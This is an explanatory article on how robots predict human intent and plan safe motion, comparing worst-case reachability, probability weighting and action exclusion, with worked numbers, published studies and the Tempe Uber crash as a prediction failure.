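# Robot planning under uncertain human intent: excluding implausible actions versus weighting predictions

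## What does a robot predict about a person, and how does it plan with the prediction?

Motion planning around people means getting a machine, such as a hospital delivery cart, a small drone or a car, to its destination without hitting anyone. Sensors can measure where a person is now, but the plan depends on where the person will be over the next few seconds, which the robot has to predict. Many prediction methods start from what the person wants, because people indoors mostly walk towards doors, chairs and tables. The robot's model of what someone wants can be wrong, though, and roboticists disagree about how much a plan should rely on it.

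Much of this research uses the same simple example. A person is walking across a room, and the robot's model includes two possible destinations for them. The robot has to get to the far side of the room. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) set up this example, and *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) developed it further. Both works include trials in which a wheeled TurtleBot robot shared the floor with a real pedestrian.

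The person's *state* is their position on the floor, given by two coordinates. Their *action* is a heading, which can be any angle. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Here, the person moves at about 0.6 metres per second in the chosen direction. The robot's top speed is also 0.6 metres per second, so it cannot rely on outrunning them. The set-up assumes that the robot measures both positions accurately, but it cannot measure the person's *intent*, which here is the one of two goals in the room that they are trying to reach.

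To make a prediction, the robot also needs a human model and a belief. A *human model* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, based on the person's state and intent. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the robot currently assigns to the possible intents, such as 50 percent for each goal. The robot updates its belief as it watches the person move.

### Two ways to model a walker

The simpler human model puts a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the person's possible headings, centred on the direction from their current position to the goal. In the two-goal example, its standard deviation is 45 degrees. This is a loose assumption, since it puts about two thirds of the probability within 45 degrees of the direct line and about 95 percent within 90 degrees. Walking directly away from the goal is about 3,000 times less probable than walking straight at it, but still possible.

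The other common choice is the Boltzmann model, which came to robotics from econometrics and mathematical psychology. It gives every action u a value Q, meaning how well that action serves the person's aim, and makes the action's probability grow exponentially with its value:

P(u | x, g) = exp(β · Q(x, u, g)) / sum of exp(β · Q(x, u′, g)) over all actions u′

Here x is the person's state and g is the goal. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) set the value of a walking step to minus the sum of its length and the distance remaining after it. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) instead used the extra distance that the step adds to the shortest route. The two versions give identical probabilities when cost is distance, because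 they differ only by the distance from the step's starting point to the goal, which is the same for every possible step from that point and cancels in the fraction.

The number β sets how strongly the model favours direct routes. For a person five metres from the goal who takes a 60-centimetre step, the table gives the probability of three possible steps relative to the direct one.

| Step | Detour | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
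|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the goal | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways | 0.64 m | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.0017 |
| Straight back | 1.2 m | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.000006 |

Psychologists interpret β as a measure of how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as *model confidence*, a measure of how closely the person's actions follow the model, and a robot can estimate it while watching the person. They tested two fixed values of β. At 0.05, the model predicts nearly random movement, and at 10, it gives a sideways step almost no probability.

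The Boltzmann model is still commonly used. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran it on a robot moving among up to five people, with as many as 21 candidate goals. The model's predictions are only as good as its value function, and with the value function they used, it sometimes predicted that people would move straight through obstacles.

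Robots also use predictors other than the Gaussian and Boltzmann models. Some assume that a person keeps a constant velocity, which works for a moment but misses any turn the person makes for a reason. Others are neural networks trained on recorded movement, which industry favours for cars. These networks capture patterns that nobody wrote down, but they can fail on behaviour unlike their training data. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of them also give no calibrated measure of their uncertainty. The Gaussian and Boltzmann models have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit.

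### Updating the belief

Each observed step is evidence about the goal, and Bayes' rule says how much. The new belief in a goal is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the observed action under that goal, divided by the same product summed over all the goals:

new b(g) = P(u | x, g) · b(g) / sum of P(u | x, g′) · b(g′) over all goals g′

Suppose one goal lies 45 degrees to the person's left and the other 45 degrees to the right, and the robot starts at 50 percent for each. The person takes a step straight toward the left-hand goal. If the person wants the left-hand goal, this is the most probable heading, so its likelihood is set to 1. If the person wants the right-hand goal, the same heading is 90 degrees off, or two standard deviations, so its likelihood is 0.135. The new belief in the left-hand goal is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135), or 88 percent. A second step in the same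 direction raises it to about 98 percent. If the first step had been only 20 degrees left of straight ahead, the belief would have risen to 71 percent.

This calculation assumes that a person's goal never changes. Bajcsy and Yin and colleagues both allow it to change between observations. If there is a 10 percent chance of a change at each step, the 88 percent falls to 80 percent before the next observation, so older observations count for less. Lu and colleagues also used a cruder method, resetting the robot's belief to equal odds once a person left a goal.

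### Why the robot keeps replanning

The robot can use its belief and a human model to run the dynamics forward and predict where the person may be in one second, two seconds and so on. It then plans a path, carries out only the first part, measures again, updates the belief and replans. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. The TurtleBot in Bajcsy's experiments planned six seconds ahead in this way, while a motion-capture system measured the pedestrian's position 200 times a second. One planner that Lu and colleagues tested used a four-second horizon, executed only the first control command and replanned 30 times a second.

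A robot has to predict a person's movement quickly. Lu and colleagues calculate that when a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second head towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is a large part of the width of a body. The time available for computation therefore limits what a robot can predict, and much recent work tries to reduce the computation each prediction needs. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, for example, Das and Ornik (2026) do this by calculating only how far someone could move in one direction, such as towards the robot.

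A robot that replans can correct many errors, because it is barely committed to a plan that looked safe two seconds ago. Fisac and colleagues accept a slightly optimistic estimate of collision risk for this reason. But replanning doesn't help when the robot can no longer act on the correction. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be moving too fast, or facing the wrong way, to miss it.

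### Drawing the line

Each time it replans, the robot must determine which of the person's possible future positions its path has to avoid. Probabilities alone do not determine this. The Gaussian model gives every heading some probability, so the person could end up anywhere within walking distance, and a robot that avoided every position with a probability above zero would have to avoid that whole area. The robot therefore has to ignore some possible positions. The positions it still takes into account form the *prediction set*.

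Designers set different limits on acceptable risk. Fisac and colleagues rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1 percent, and said that a system's designers or operators should choose the acceptable figure. Lu and colleagues applied a heavy penalty wherever the probability reached 10 percent. Some planners have no explicit limit. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) built a robot that meets a moving person in a crowd. It weighs a penalty for coming too close against a reward for arriving and a small penalty for each passing moment. The size of the penalty for coming too close implicitly sets the limit, because it determines how much risk the robot will accept to save a second.

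Three approaches differ in how they arrive at the positions to avoid.

*Worst-case planning* leaves the human model out. The robot avoids every position that the person could physically reach in the time available.

*Weighting* uses the full human model. The robot computes the probability of each future position and avoids the likely ones, so the size and shape of the region it avoids depend on the exact probabilities.

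*Exclusion*, which Bansal and colleagues proposed with the two-goal example, uses the model only to discard actions whose probability falls below a threshold, δ. The robot then guards equally against everything the person could do with the remaining actions, regardless of their probabilities.

### What counts as safe, and what safety costs

Most of these researchers define safety as not colliding. Fisac and colleagues specify a *keep-out set*, the combinations of robot and human positions that must never occur. For their small drone, these included any position inside a square 30 centimetres across centred on the person, at any height. Gupta and colleagues penalise only what they regard as the robot's own fault, so a robot that comes too near a person incurs a penalty only if it is moving. A robot can satisfy that rule by stopping, even in front of someone who then walks into it. These definitions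 cover physical distance and leave out whether the person feels at ease.

*Conservatism* is the space or progress a robot gives up to stay safe. Bajcsy measures it as the percentage of the region a person could physically reach that the prediction set covers, so worst-case planning scores 100 percent. Operators care about detours and delays, which this percentage captures only indirectly, since the same percentage causes far more of both in a corridor than in a hall. Using probabilities does not guarantee low conservatism. With several people in the room, Lu and colleagues found that their predictions filled most of the free floor, and the robot could move again only after they ruled out sudden fast movement by people who were standing still.

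### How the model can be wrong

A mismatch between the human model and the real person is a *misspecification*. Bajcsy tests three kinds.

An *unmodelled goal* is a destination missing from the robot's list. In the two-goal room, the person may be walking to a third place, midway between the two listed goals. Every step straight ahead is then 45 degrees off both goals, so the two likelihoods are equal and the belief stays at 50–50 however long the robot watches. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed goals, so none goes to the third place. No single step looks suspicious, because with these numbers a step straight ahead is slightly more probable than one directly towards either goal. But over the planning horizon, the predicted person drifts steadily to one side under each hypothesis, so the middle of the room, where the real person will be, gets less and less of the probability.

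With an *unmodelled obstacle*, the person's goal is on the robot's list, but the robot's model leaves out whatever keeps the person from walking straight to it. Fisac and colleagues used the example of a coffee spill on the floor. A person who passes the spill on its left on the way to the right-hand goal appears to be heading for the left-hand goal. Three headings of 20 degrees to the left are enough to raise the robot's belief in the wrong goal above 90 percent. This is arguably worse than the missing goal, because the robot becomes confident in a wrong prediction.

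The remaining kind is a wrong assumption about *how directly people walk*, which the model represents with the 45-degree spread or the value of β. The robot leaves more room than necessary for someone who walks straight to the goal, while someone who dawdles, looks at a phone or doubles back will keep taking actions that the model rates as very unlikely.

Real failures can rarely be traced to a single cause. Lu and colleagues saw near-misses between the robot and people in their trials and attributed them to a mix of tracking errors and model mismatch. They also saw people change course because of the robot, which a model of a person walking alone cannot represent.

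In the best-known case, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which at the car's 45 miles per hour is roughly 110 metres. It kept tracking her but never predicted her path correctly, and by the time it registered that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what the braking system could handle. The agency's report, as quoted in Fortune (2019), found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and a passage in Streetsblog (2019) describes the failure as one of predicting her goal. This is very nearly an unmodelled goal in the sense above. Another fault was that the software kept reclassifying her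 as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change upset the predicted path. But even with more than five seconds of new measurements, the system did not arrive at a hypothesis that its designers had left out.

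## What does it cost to guard against everything a person could do?

To guard against every motion a pedestrian could make, a car would need only a figure for how fast people can move, not a hypothesis about where they cross the road. But a person can reach many places in a few seconds, and the car would have to allow for all of them.

### The full forward reachable set

The *full forward reachable set* contains every state a person could reach by a given time, using any action they are physically capable of. In the two-goal example, the person walks at 0.6 metres per second and can turn instantly, so the set is a disc centred on their current position. Its radius grows in proportion to time, so its area grows with the square of time. After one second the disc covers just over 1 square metre. After three seconds its radius is 1.8 metres and it covers about 10 square metres. After six seconds,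 the planning horizon of the TurtleBot in the earlier trials, it covers about 41 square metres.

Few rooms are large enough for a robot to avoid everywhere a person could go in the next few seconds. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) simulate a robot in a room 9.6 metres by 5.4. Even at this slow walk, someone standing in the middle could reach about two thirds of the room within six seconds. When Bajcsy had the robot in the two-goal room avoid everywhere the person could reach, the robot had to leave the room entirely.

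The robot is no faster than the person, so it can safely plan to reach a spot only if that spot is closer to the robot than to the person. This rules out any destination on the far side of the person. Waiting also becomes unsafe once the disc has grown enough to reach the robot.

A disc needs no special method. But a car cannot move sideways, and a person at a run cannot reverse in an instant, so their reachable sets have less convenient shapes. Engineers can compute these with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which Bansal and colleagues also used:

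∂V/∂t + max over u of [∇V · f(x, u)] = 0, starting from V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

V has a value at every state x and time t, and the person can reach x by time t wherever that value is zero or less. The starting function ℓ(x) is the distance from x to the edge of the small region where the person is now, with a negative sign inside the region. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes at a fixed state. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, which is straight outwards at the edge of the reachable set, and f(x, u) is the person's velocity when they take action u. Their dot product is the speed at which the action moves the edge outwards, and taking the maximum selects the action that moves it outwards fastest.

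For the walker, the best action is always to head straight out, so V at any spot outside the set falls by 0.6 every second. At a spot 1.8 metres from the edge, V starts at 1.8 and reaches zero after three seconds, which matches the disc. Exclusion uses the equation but takes the maximum over fewer actions, which gives a smaller set.

Computers usually solve the equation on a grid, which limits how many dimensions they can handle. With 100 points along each dimension, covering every position on a flat floor takes 10,000 points, and covering a four-dimensional state, such as a robot's position, speed and heading, takes 100 million.

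### Crediting the robot with evasive action

Avoiding the forward set is stricter than safety requires. The robot has to choose its whole path now, and that path has to stay clear whatever the person does later, even though a real robot watches the person and can dodge.

The *backward reachable tube* takes this into account. It contains every joint state of robot and person from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a collision within the horizon, even with its best evasive action. To find it, engineers set up a game of pursuit. The person tries to cause a collision, the robot tries to escape, and both play as well as their dynamics allow. Hu and colleagues compute the tube with a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that has two players. With a for the robot's action and u for the person's, it reads:

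min { ∂W/∂t + max over a of min over u of [∇W · f(x, a, u)], c(x) − W } = 0

Here x is the person's position relative to the robot, along with anything else that affects the chase, such as the robot's speed. The function c(x) is the current gap between the two bodies, which is negative if they overlap. W is the smallest gap that will occur before the horizon ends if the robot tries to keep the gap wide and the person tries to close it. The tube is the set of states where W is zero or less.

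The first expression inside the braces works like the forward equation, except that the robot picks the action that raises W most and the person picks the one that lowers it most. The expression c(x) − W keeps W from exceeding the present gap, so W still reflects a collision even if the two bodies separate afterwards. The computation starts from the colliding states and works backwards in time, which gives the tube its name.

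A simple case shows how much evasive action shrinks the region the robot must avoid. Suppose the robot can move in any direction at 0.6 metres per second on open floor, and the person chases it at the same speed. The person never gains on the robot, so the tube doesn't grow and the robot only has to avoid touching them, whereas the forward disc reaches a radius of 1.8 metres in three seconds. If the person walks at 0.8 metres per second, they gain 20 centimetres a second, so after three seconds the tube extends 0.6 metres beyond the point of contact, while the forward disc has a radius of 2.4 metres. In general, any path that avoids the forward set also avoids the tube, but many paths outside the tube cross the forward set.

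Real robots gain less because they are less agile. The robot that Hu and colleagues simulate can speed up or slow down by at most 0.5 m/s² and turn at most 29 degrees per second, so a quarter turn takes about three seconds. It must also avoid walls. Hu and colleagues use one tube for the walls and another for the person, and checking them separately can miss a case where the only escape from the person leads into a wall.

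Engineers often build the tube into a *safety filter*, which lets the robot follow its own plan until it reaches the edge of the tube, then takes over with the best evasive action. Hu and colleagues instead had the planner discard any step that the tube ruled out. They tested this in simulation with people who walked at 0.8 metres per second and never reacted to the robot. In one test, the robot met a person head-on. In the other, it patrolled four points on alternate sides of a line along which people kept coming. The team ran each test five times.

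A planner that treated each person as a stationary obstacle failed every head-on test and four of the five patrols. A planner that discarded only the steps that landed inside the tube completed all five patrols, averaging 31 seconds, but still failed all five head-on tests. A stricter planner that also discarded steps that brought the robot towards the tube too quickly succeeded every time. The robot then began to turn aside when the person was still about 3.5 metres away, and the patrols took 40 seconds.

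Hu and colleagues attribute the head-on failures to the robot starting its manoeuvre too late, given its limited ability to turn. But the tube is supposed to account for those limits, so approximation is a likelier cause. Their planner checks the tube only at separate points in time, up to half a second apart, and the tube covers only a fixed horizon. The guarantee applies to the exact mathematical game, and an implementation needs some margin to preserve it. In these tests, the margin made the patrols 28 percent slower.

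The game also treats the person as an adversary, though people almost never act that way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can make the robot overly cautious, and they relax their rule when the person is far away or the robot is facing elsewhere. In simulated traffic, Bajcsy found that guarding against the full tube can lead a car to abandon a merge even when the other driver is making room for it.

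### The freezing robot

A cautious robot among many people may find no acceptable path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, even though a workable path usually exists.

Worst-case planning reaches this point early. In a busy canteen, with one person per square metre and a walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the discs around the people have a total area equal to that of the floor in just under a second.

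Predicting people more precisely shrinks the area a robot must avoid around each of them, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that this cannot always leave the robot a free path. He imagines a robot that knows exactly where everybody will walk and scores each candidate path by its length and a penalty for any collision. Adding another person to a room of fixed size can only reduce the free space, so the best remaining path's score can only stay the same or get worse, and in a dense enough crowd no free path is left. Uncertainty makes the problem worse by enlarging the area each person might occupy.

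Trautman traces the flaw to the assumption that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does. Pedestrians make room for one another. Several people walking shoulder to shoulder will part to let someone through, but a robot that doesn't expect this has to go around the whole line. In one of his trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

His alternative treats the robot as a member of the crowd and predicts everyone's movements jointly, with each person giving way a little. He rejects the simpler assumption that people will always yield to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If someone does not give way, the robot keeps predicting that they will until it gets close enough for the evidence to outweigh its initial assumption, and then it steers round them.

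Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall during busy hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A common type of reactive planner did not work above 0.55 people per square metre. So freezing and dodging made the robot less safe as well as slower.

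This is good evidence that robots in crowds should expect some cooperation. Worst-case planning cannot rely on people stepping aside, because that is a prediction about their behaviour, and the guarantee must hold for every possible motion. The backward tube has the same limitation, because it assumes that the robot reacts sensibly but the person is trying to cause a collision.

### How fast is a person?

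Worst-case planning needs no list of goals, but someone has to choose a top speed for the person. That choice matters because the area of the disc grows with the square of the speed.

For industrial machinery, designers can take a figure from the international standard ISO 13855, which sets out how far from a hazard to put safeguards such as light curtains, laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), came out in November 2024 and replaced the one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives the speeds as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for the arms and hands. The required distance is:

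S = K × T + D + Z

K is the speed, and T is the time between the safeguard detecting someone and the machine becoming safe. D is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers supplementary allowances. If a machine takes half a second to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres, so the safeguard must be at least 80 centimetres plus D and Z from the hazard. The 2024 edition also introduces a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown, which is similar to a robot facing the disc.

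The table shows what different speeds mean for a robot that looks three seconds ahead.

| Assumed speed | Where the figure comes from | Radius after 3 s | Area after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | the two-goal example | 1.8 m | 10 m² |
| 0.8 m/s | Hu and colleagues | 2.4 m | 18 m² |
| 1.42 m/s | walking speed in Lu and colleagues | 4.3 m | 57 m² |
| 1.6 m/s | ISO 13855, walking | 4.8 m | 72 m² |
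| 2.0 m/s | ISO 13855, arms and hands | 6.0 m | 113 m² |

Using the industrial walking speed instead of the research example's makes the disc seven times larger. People can move faster still, and someone jogging at 3 metres per second covers nearly twice the distance that the walking figure allows. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and it applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. It describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower.

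In practice, worst-case planning guards only against what a person could do without exceeding a maximum speed listed in a table. It therefore excludes some actions too, but it applies the same limit to everyone and ignores where they are going. For cars, traffic law can supply similar limits.

A wrong limit breaks the guarantee, just as a missing goal breaks a prediction, and tests can easily fail to reveal it. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, people walked at exactly 0.8 metres per second, the limit used for the tube and half the ISO figure, so the trials tested the planner only with a correct speed limit.

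Still, a speed limit is much easier to get right than a model of what people want. A designer can check it by measuring how fast people move in a building, and can raise it if unsure. There is no equally simple way to make a list of goals more cautious.

### Reducing the cost without predicting intent

The size of the disc depends on speed and time. Designers can't do much about people's speed, but they can shorten the time.

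A robot can operate safely if it shows at each moment that it could stop before anyone reached it, without proving in advance that its entire journey is safe. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes how SARA shield, a safety system for robot arms that work next to people, does this. At every control step, the system takes the next small piece of the intended motion and adds a manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop. It then computes all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy until the stop is complete, assuming in the usual version that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If none of that space overlaps the arm's path, the arm carries out the step. Otherwise, it continues along the last motion that passed the check, which ends in a stop. Since the arm starts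 from rest and always has a checked way to stop, the guarantee carries over from each step to the next.

This shortens the prediction from the length of the journey to one control step plus the braking time. If a mobile robot can slow by 0.5 metres per second every second and a person walks at the ISO speed, the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop from 0.75 metres per second, and the person can walk 2.4 metres in that time. From 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs 0.5 seconds, and the person can walk only 0.8 metres. Cutting the robot's speed to a third therefore shrinks the disc the person could reach to a ninth of its area. The robot has to move slowly whenever somebody is near, but it can keep going in places where a six-second forecast would leave it no room.

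Tracking the parts of the body separately saves more space. Industrial robots conventionally stop if anything enters a marked zone. Thumm and colleagues point out that this rule treats every object as a person, and every person as a cylinder as wide as their outstretched arms.

All of this relies on a stationary robot being safe. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to a workbench, but a car that stops in a fast lane or a cart that stops across a fire exit avoids one danger but creates another.

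#### Allowing gentle contact

Some jobs leave no room for avoidance. A robot that helps a disabled person to dress has to draw a sleeve along their arm, and if it must rule out every possible contact it will never start. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore count a situation as safe if the robot avoids the person or if any impact would be harmless. They measure how hard the impact could be with the formula:

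Ω = (e + 1) · |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The robot and person have velocities v_R and v_H and masses m_R and m_H, and e describes how strongly the two bodies bounce off each other. The robot may touch the person as long as Ω stays below a chosen limit. Halving the difference in velocity halves Ω, so the robot can work close to an arm if it moves slowly or moves with the arm. The formula treats both bodies as free to recoil, so it underestimates the danger to a hand trapped against a table.

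Li and colleagues found that allowing safe impacts made the robot considerably more efficient in a simulated reaching task and in real dressing trials. Their planner also learned a model of how the person moves, so these results do not show how much gentle contact would help with purely worst-case predictions. The formula includes the person's velocity, and a worst-case planner would have to allow for a hand moving toward the robot at 2 metres per second. Depending on the limit, that speed alone could rule out contact.

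An earlier version of SARA shield avoids this difficulty by checking only the robot's kinetic energy. Thumm and colleagues explain that it permits contact when this energy is below the levels that cause pain or injury. The robot's mass and speed are known, so it can apply the test without predicting anything about the person. The test does not protect somebody who runs into the arm, though people can also be hurt by running into stationary objects.

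#### Computing less

Other methods leave the size of the avoided region as it is and reduce the time a computer needs to find it.

Hu and colleagues solve the pursuit game before the robot is switched on and store W in a table. The game depends on the person's position relative to the robot, so a single table works in any room and for any number of people, each checked in turn. While driving, the robot only looks up values. Checking 140 possible states took about 25 microseconds, roughly three times as long as an ordinary check for obstacles. But the table is computed for a particular walking speed, so if the designers decide that 0.8 metres per second was too low, they have to solve the game again.

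The single-direction method of Das and Ornik suits cases where the moving object's dynamics are themselves uncertain, for instance because nobody knows exactly how sharply a vehicle responds to its steering. The standard approach computes a set that contains everything any plausible version of the vehicle could do. Das and Ornik pick one version that gets nearly as far as any in the chosen direction and compute the reachable set for that version alone. On a model of a small car, this took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.46 for the standard approach. The advantage disappears beyond two directions, because the method has to be rerun for each one, while the full set covers all of them.

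In the reported directions, the faster answer also fell up to 4.8 percent short of the full set, so a planner that needs a strict guarantee would have to add the difference back as a margin. The method doesn't help with a pedestrian who can turn instantly, because the furthest they can get in any direction is their speed multiplied by the time.

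## How does a robot plan with probabilities over human actions?

To plan by weighting predictions, a robot has to turn its belief about the person's intent into probabilities for their next action and then their later positions, and use these to choose a path.

### From a belief to future positions

To get the probability of an action, the robot averages the human model's predictions for the different goals, using its belief as the weights:

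P(u | x) = sum of b(g) · P(u | x, g) over all goals g

In the two-goal room, one step to the left raised the robot's belief that the person was heading for the left-hand goal to 88 percent. The person's next step then has a relative probability of 0.90 toward the left-hand goal, 0.61 straight ahead and 0.24 toward the right-hand goal, where 1 is the probability of walking straight at a goal that the robot is certain of.

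For later positions, the robot takes each goal separately and works forward one step at a time:

P(x′ at step k+1 | g) = sum of P(u | x, g) · P(x at step k | g)

The sum covers every position x and action u that would bring the person to x′. At the end, the robot averages the results for the different goals, again using its belief.

It has to keep the goals separate until then. Bajcsy warns that averaging at every step amounts to modelling a person who chooses a goal again at each step. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely and people always walk straight to their goal. The chance that someone heads left ten times in a row should be one half, but averaging at every step makes it 1 in 1,024. The predictions then cluster between the two goals, where nobody in this example walks.

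### When the goal can change

This calculation assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout the forecast. If they may switch at any step, the forecast has to cover every possible sequence of goals, such as left-left-right. The number of sequences is the number of goals raised to the power of the number of steps. Bajcsy's exact predictor had to track 2,048 sequences for two goals and 11 steps, which covered 1.8 seconds, and longer forecasts took too long to compute. With 21 goals, as in one of the trials by Lu and colleagues, six steps would give about 86 million sequences.

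The growth comes from treating each sequence as a separate forecast. In this model, the person's next move depends only on their current position and goal, so a program could merge all histories that end at the same position with the same goal. Computation would then grow only in proportion to the horizon, but each step would still require a lot of it. The planning grid that Lu and colleagues used had 81,510 cells, and their model had 21 goals, 96 possible actions and five values of model confidence, so a sum over every combination has about 820 million terms per step.

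### Sampling on a graphics processor

Lu and colleagues avoid the full sum by simulating a random sample of walks. Their program makes 8,192 copies of the person, called particles, at the current position. It gives each particle a goal and a value of β, drawn at random according to the belief. At each step, the program draws an action for each particle from the Boltzmann model and moves the particle. It then smooths the particles' positions slightly and counts how many fall in each cell of a grid. If 82 of the 8,192 land in a cell, the program estimates about a 1 percent chance that the person will be there.

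The particles do not affect one another, so a graphics processor, which can do thousands of simple calculations at once, can move them all in parallel. A ten-step forecast for one person took 8 milliseconds, or 125 forecasts a second. A two-step forecast took 7 milliseconds, so a longer horizon adds little time.

With compiled code on both sides, the graphics processor is about 29 times faster than an ordinary processor, which takes 0.23 seconds. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speedup, but that compares the graphics processor with uncompiled Python code, which took 2.5 seconds on the ordinary processor. In the trial with five people and 21 goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second.

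Sampling also handles changes of intent well, because letting a particle switch goals partway through requires only one more random draw per step. In Lu and colleagues' published algorithm, however, each particle keeps its goal to the end, so a person's change of mind affects only later forecasts.

Rare events are harder to sample. With 8,192 particles, an estimate of a 1 percent probability is typically off by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is good enough for most purposes. But if an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will occur in none of the particles in 44 percent of forecasts.

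### Capping the probability of a collision

Once the robot has probabilities for each future moment, it can calculate the risk of a candidate path by adding up, at each moment, the probabilities of all the positions where the person would touch the robot. A drone never follows its plan exactly, so Fisac and colleagues calculate beforehand how far it can stray, and include every position where the person could touch it anywhere within that distance. Their planner therefore assumes the worst case for the drone's own errors but uses probabilities for the person.

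With several people, Bajcsy multiplies the chances of not hitting each one, which assumes that they move independently. Three people who each pose a 0.5 percent risk then pose a total risk of about 1.5 percent. Lu and colleagues use only the highest of the people's probabilities in each cell, so if all three might be in the same cells, they calculate a total risk of 0.5 percent.

A *chance constraint* is a cap on the probability of a collision, such as the 1 percent limit that Fisac and colleagues set. Their planner looks for the path with the lowest cost in distance and time that satisfies:

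P(collision at any time up to the horizon) ≤ 1 percent

In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) used a cap of 5 percent at each moment for a wheeled robot in a busy corridor. A model predictive path integral (MPPI) planner simulates several hundred random variations on the robot's current plan, scores them and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. Their version adds a heavy penalty to any variation that breaks the cap.

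In simulations with 12 pedestrians, their robot reached the end of the corridor without a collision in 98 percent of runs. A version that planned around only the average predicted path of each pedestrian did so in 43 percent. The safer robot took less than a second longer on a 19-second trip. The predictions were slightly wrong, because the planner assumed that pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, while the simulated pedestrians steered around each other and the robot. In a 65-second trial with real people, the robot had no collisions, though the estimated risk peaked at 5.4 percent, just over the cap.

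This kind of planner can't enforce a cap strictly, because it averages paths. If one good path passes a person on the left and an equally good one passes on the right, their average may go through the person. Trevisan and colleagues accept this because the robot keeps replanning, and the tie eventually breaks.

### How risky is a whole path?

A path can stay under a cap at every moment and still be too risky overall. To calculate the total exactly, Fisac and colleagues would need probabilities for entire walks, and they judged that this would take too long for a robot that has to plan in real time. They use the risk at the single riskiest moment instead:

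P(collision on the path) ≈ highest P(collision at time t) over all t

A path's total collision risk is at least the risk at its riskiest moment, because the total includes that moment, and it can be much higher. Suppose a path has five moments, each with an independent 0.8 percent risk of collision. The chance of getting through all five is 0.992⁵, or 96.1 percent, so the total risk is 3.9 percent. The path still passes a 1 percent cap applied to each moment separately.

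Fisac and colleagues reject the independence assumption as unrealistic. Someone who is in the robot's way now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, so the two moments mostly share the same risk. Treating moments as independent would also make the total risk depend on how finely the program divides time. If it checked the same path at 50 moments instead of five, again with a 0.8 percent risk at each, the total would be 33 percent.

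The risk at the riskiest moment is therefore a reasonable estimate of the whole path's risk when there is one close pass, but it is too low when the dangers are separate. In the two-goal room, the robot's path might cross the way to the left-hand goal after two seconds and the way to the right-hand goal after four. The person takes only one of these routes, so a 0.8 percent risk at each crossing adds up to 1.6 percent.

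Replanning makes up for some of this optimism, but the researchers later softened their claim. Fisac and colleagues (2018) promised paths that would be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". In the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) say that the paths meet the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

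Engineers who want to be sure of staying under the cap can use Boole's inequality:

P(collision at any time) ≤ sum of P(collision at time t) over all t

This holds regardless of how the moments are related. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to divide a total risk allowance among separate constraints. With a 1 percent cap and five moments, an equal split allows 0.2 percent per moment, so the path with a 0.8 percent risk at each moment fails. The drawback is that this approach tends to be quite conservative in practice, even with the best possible split, according to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025).

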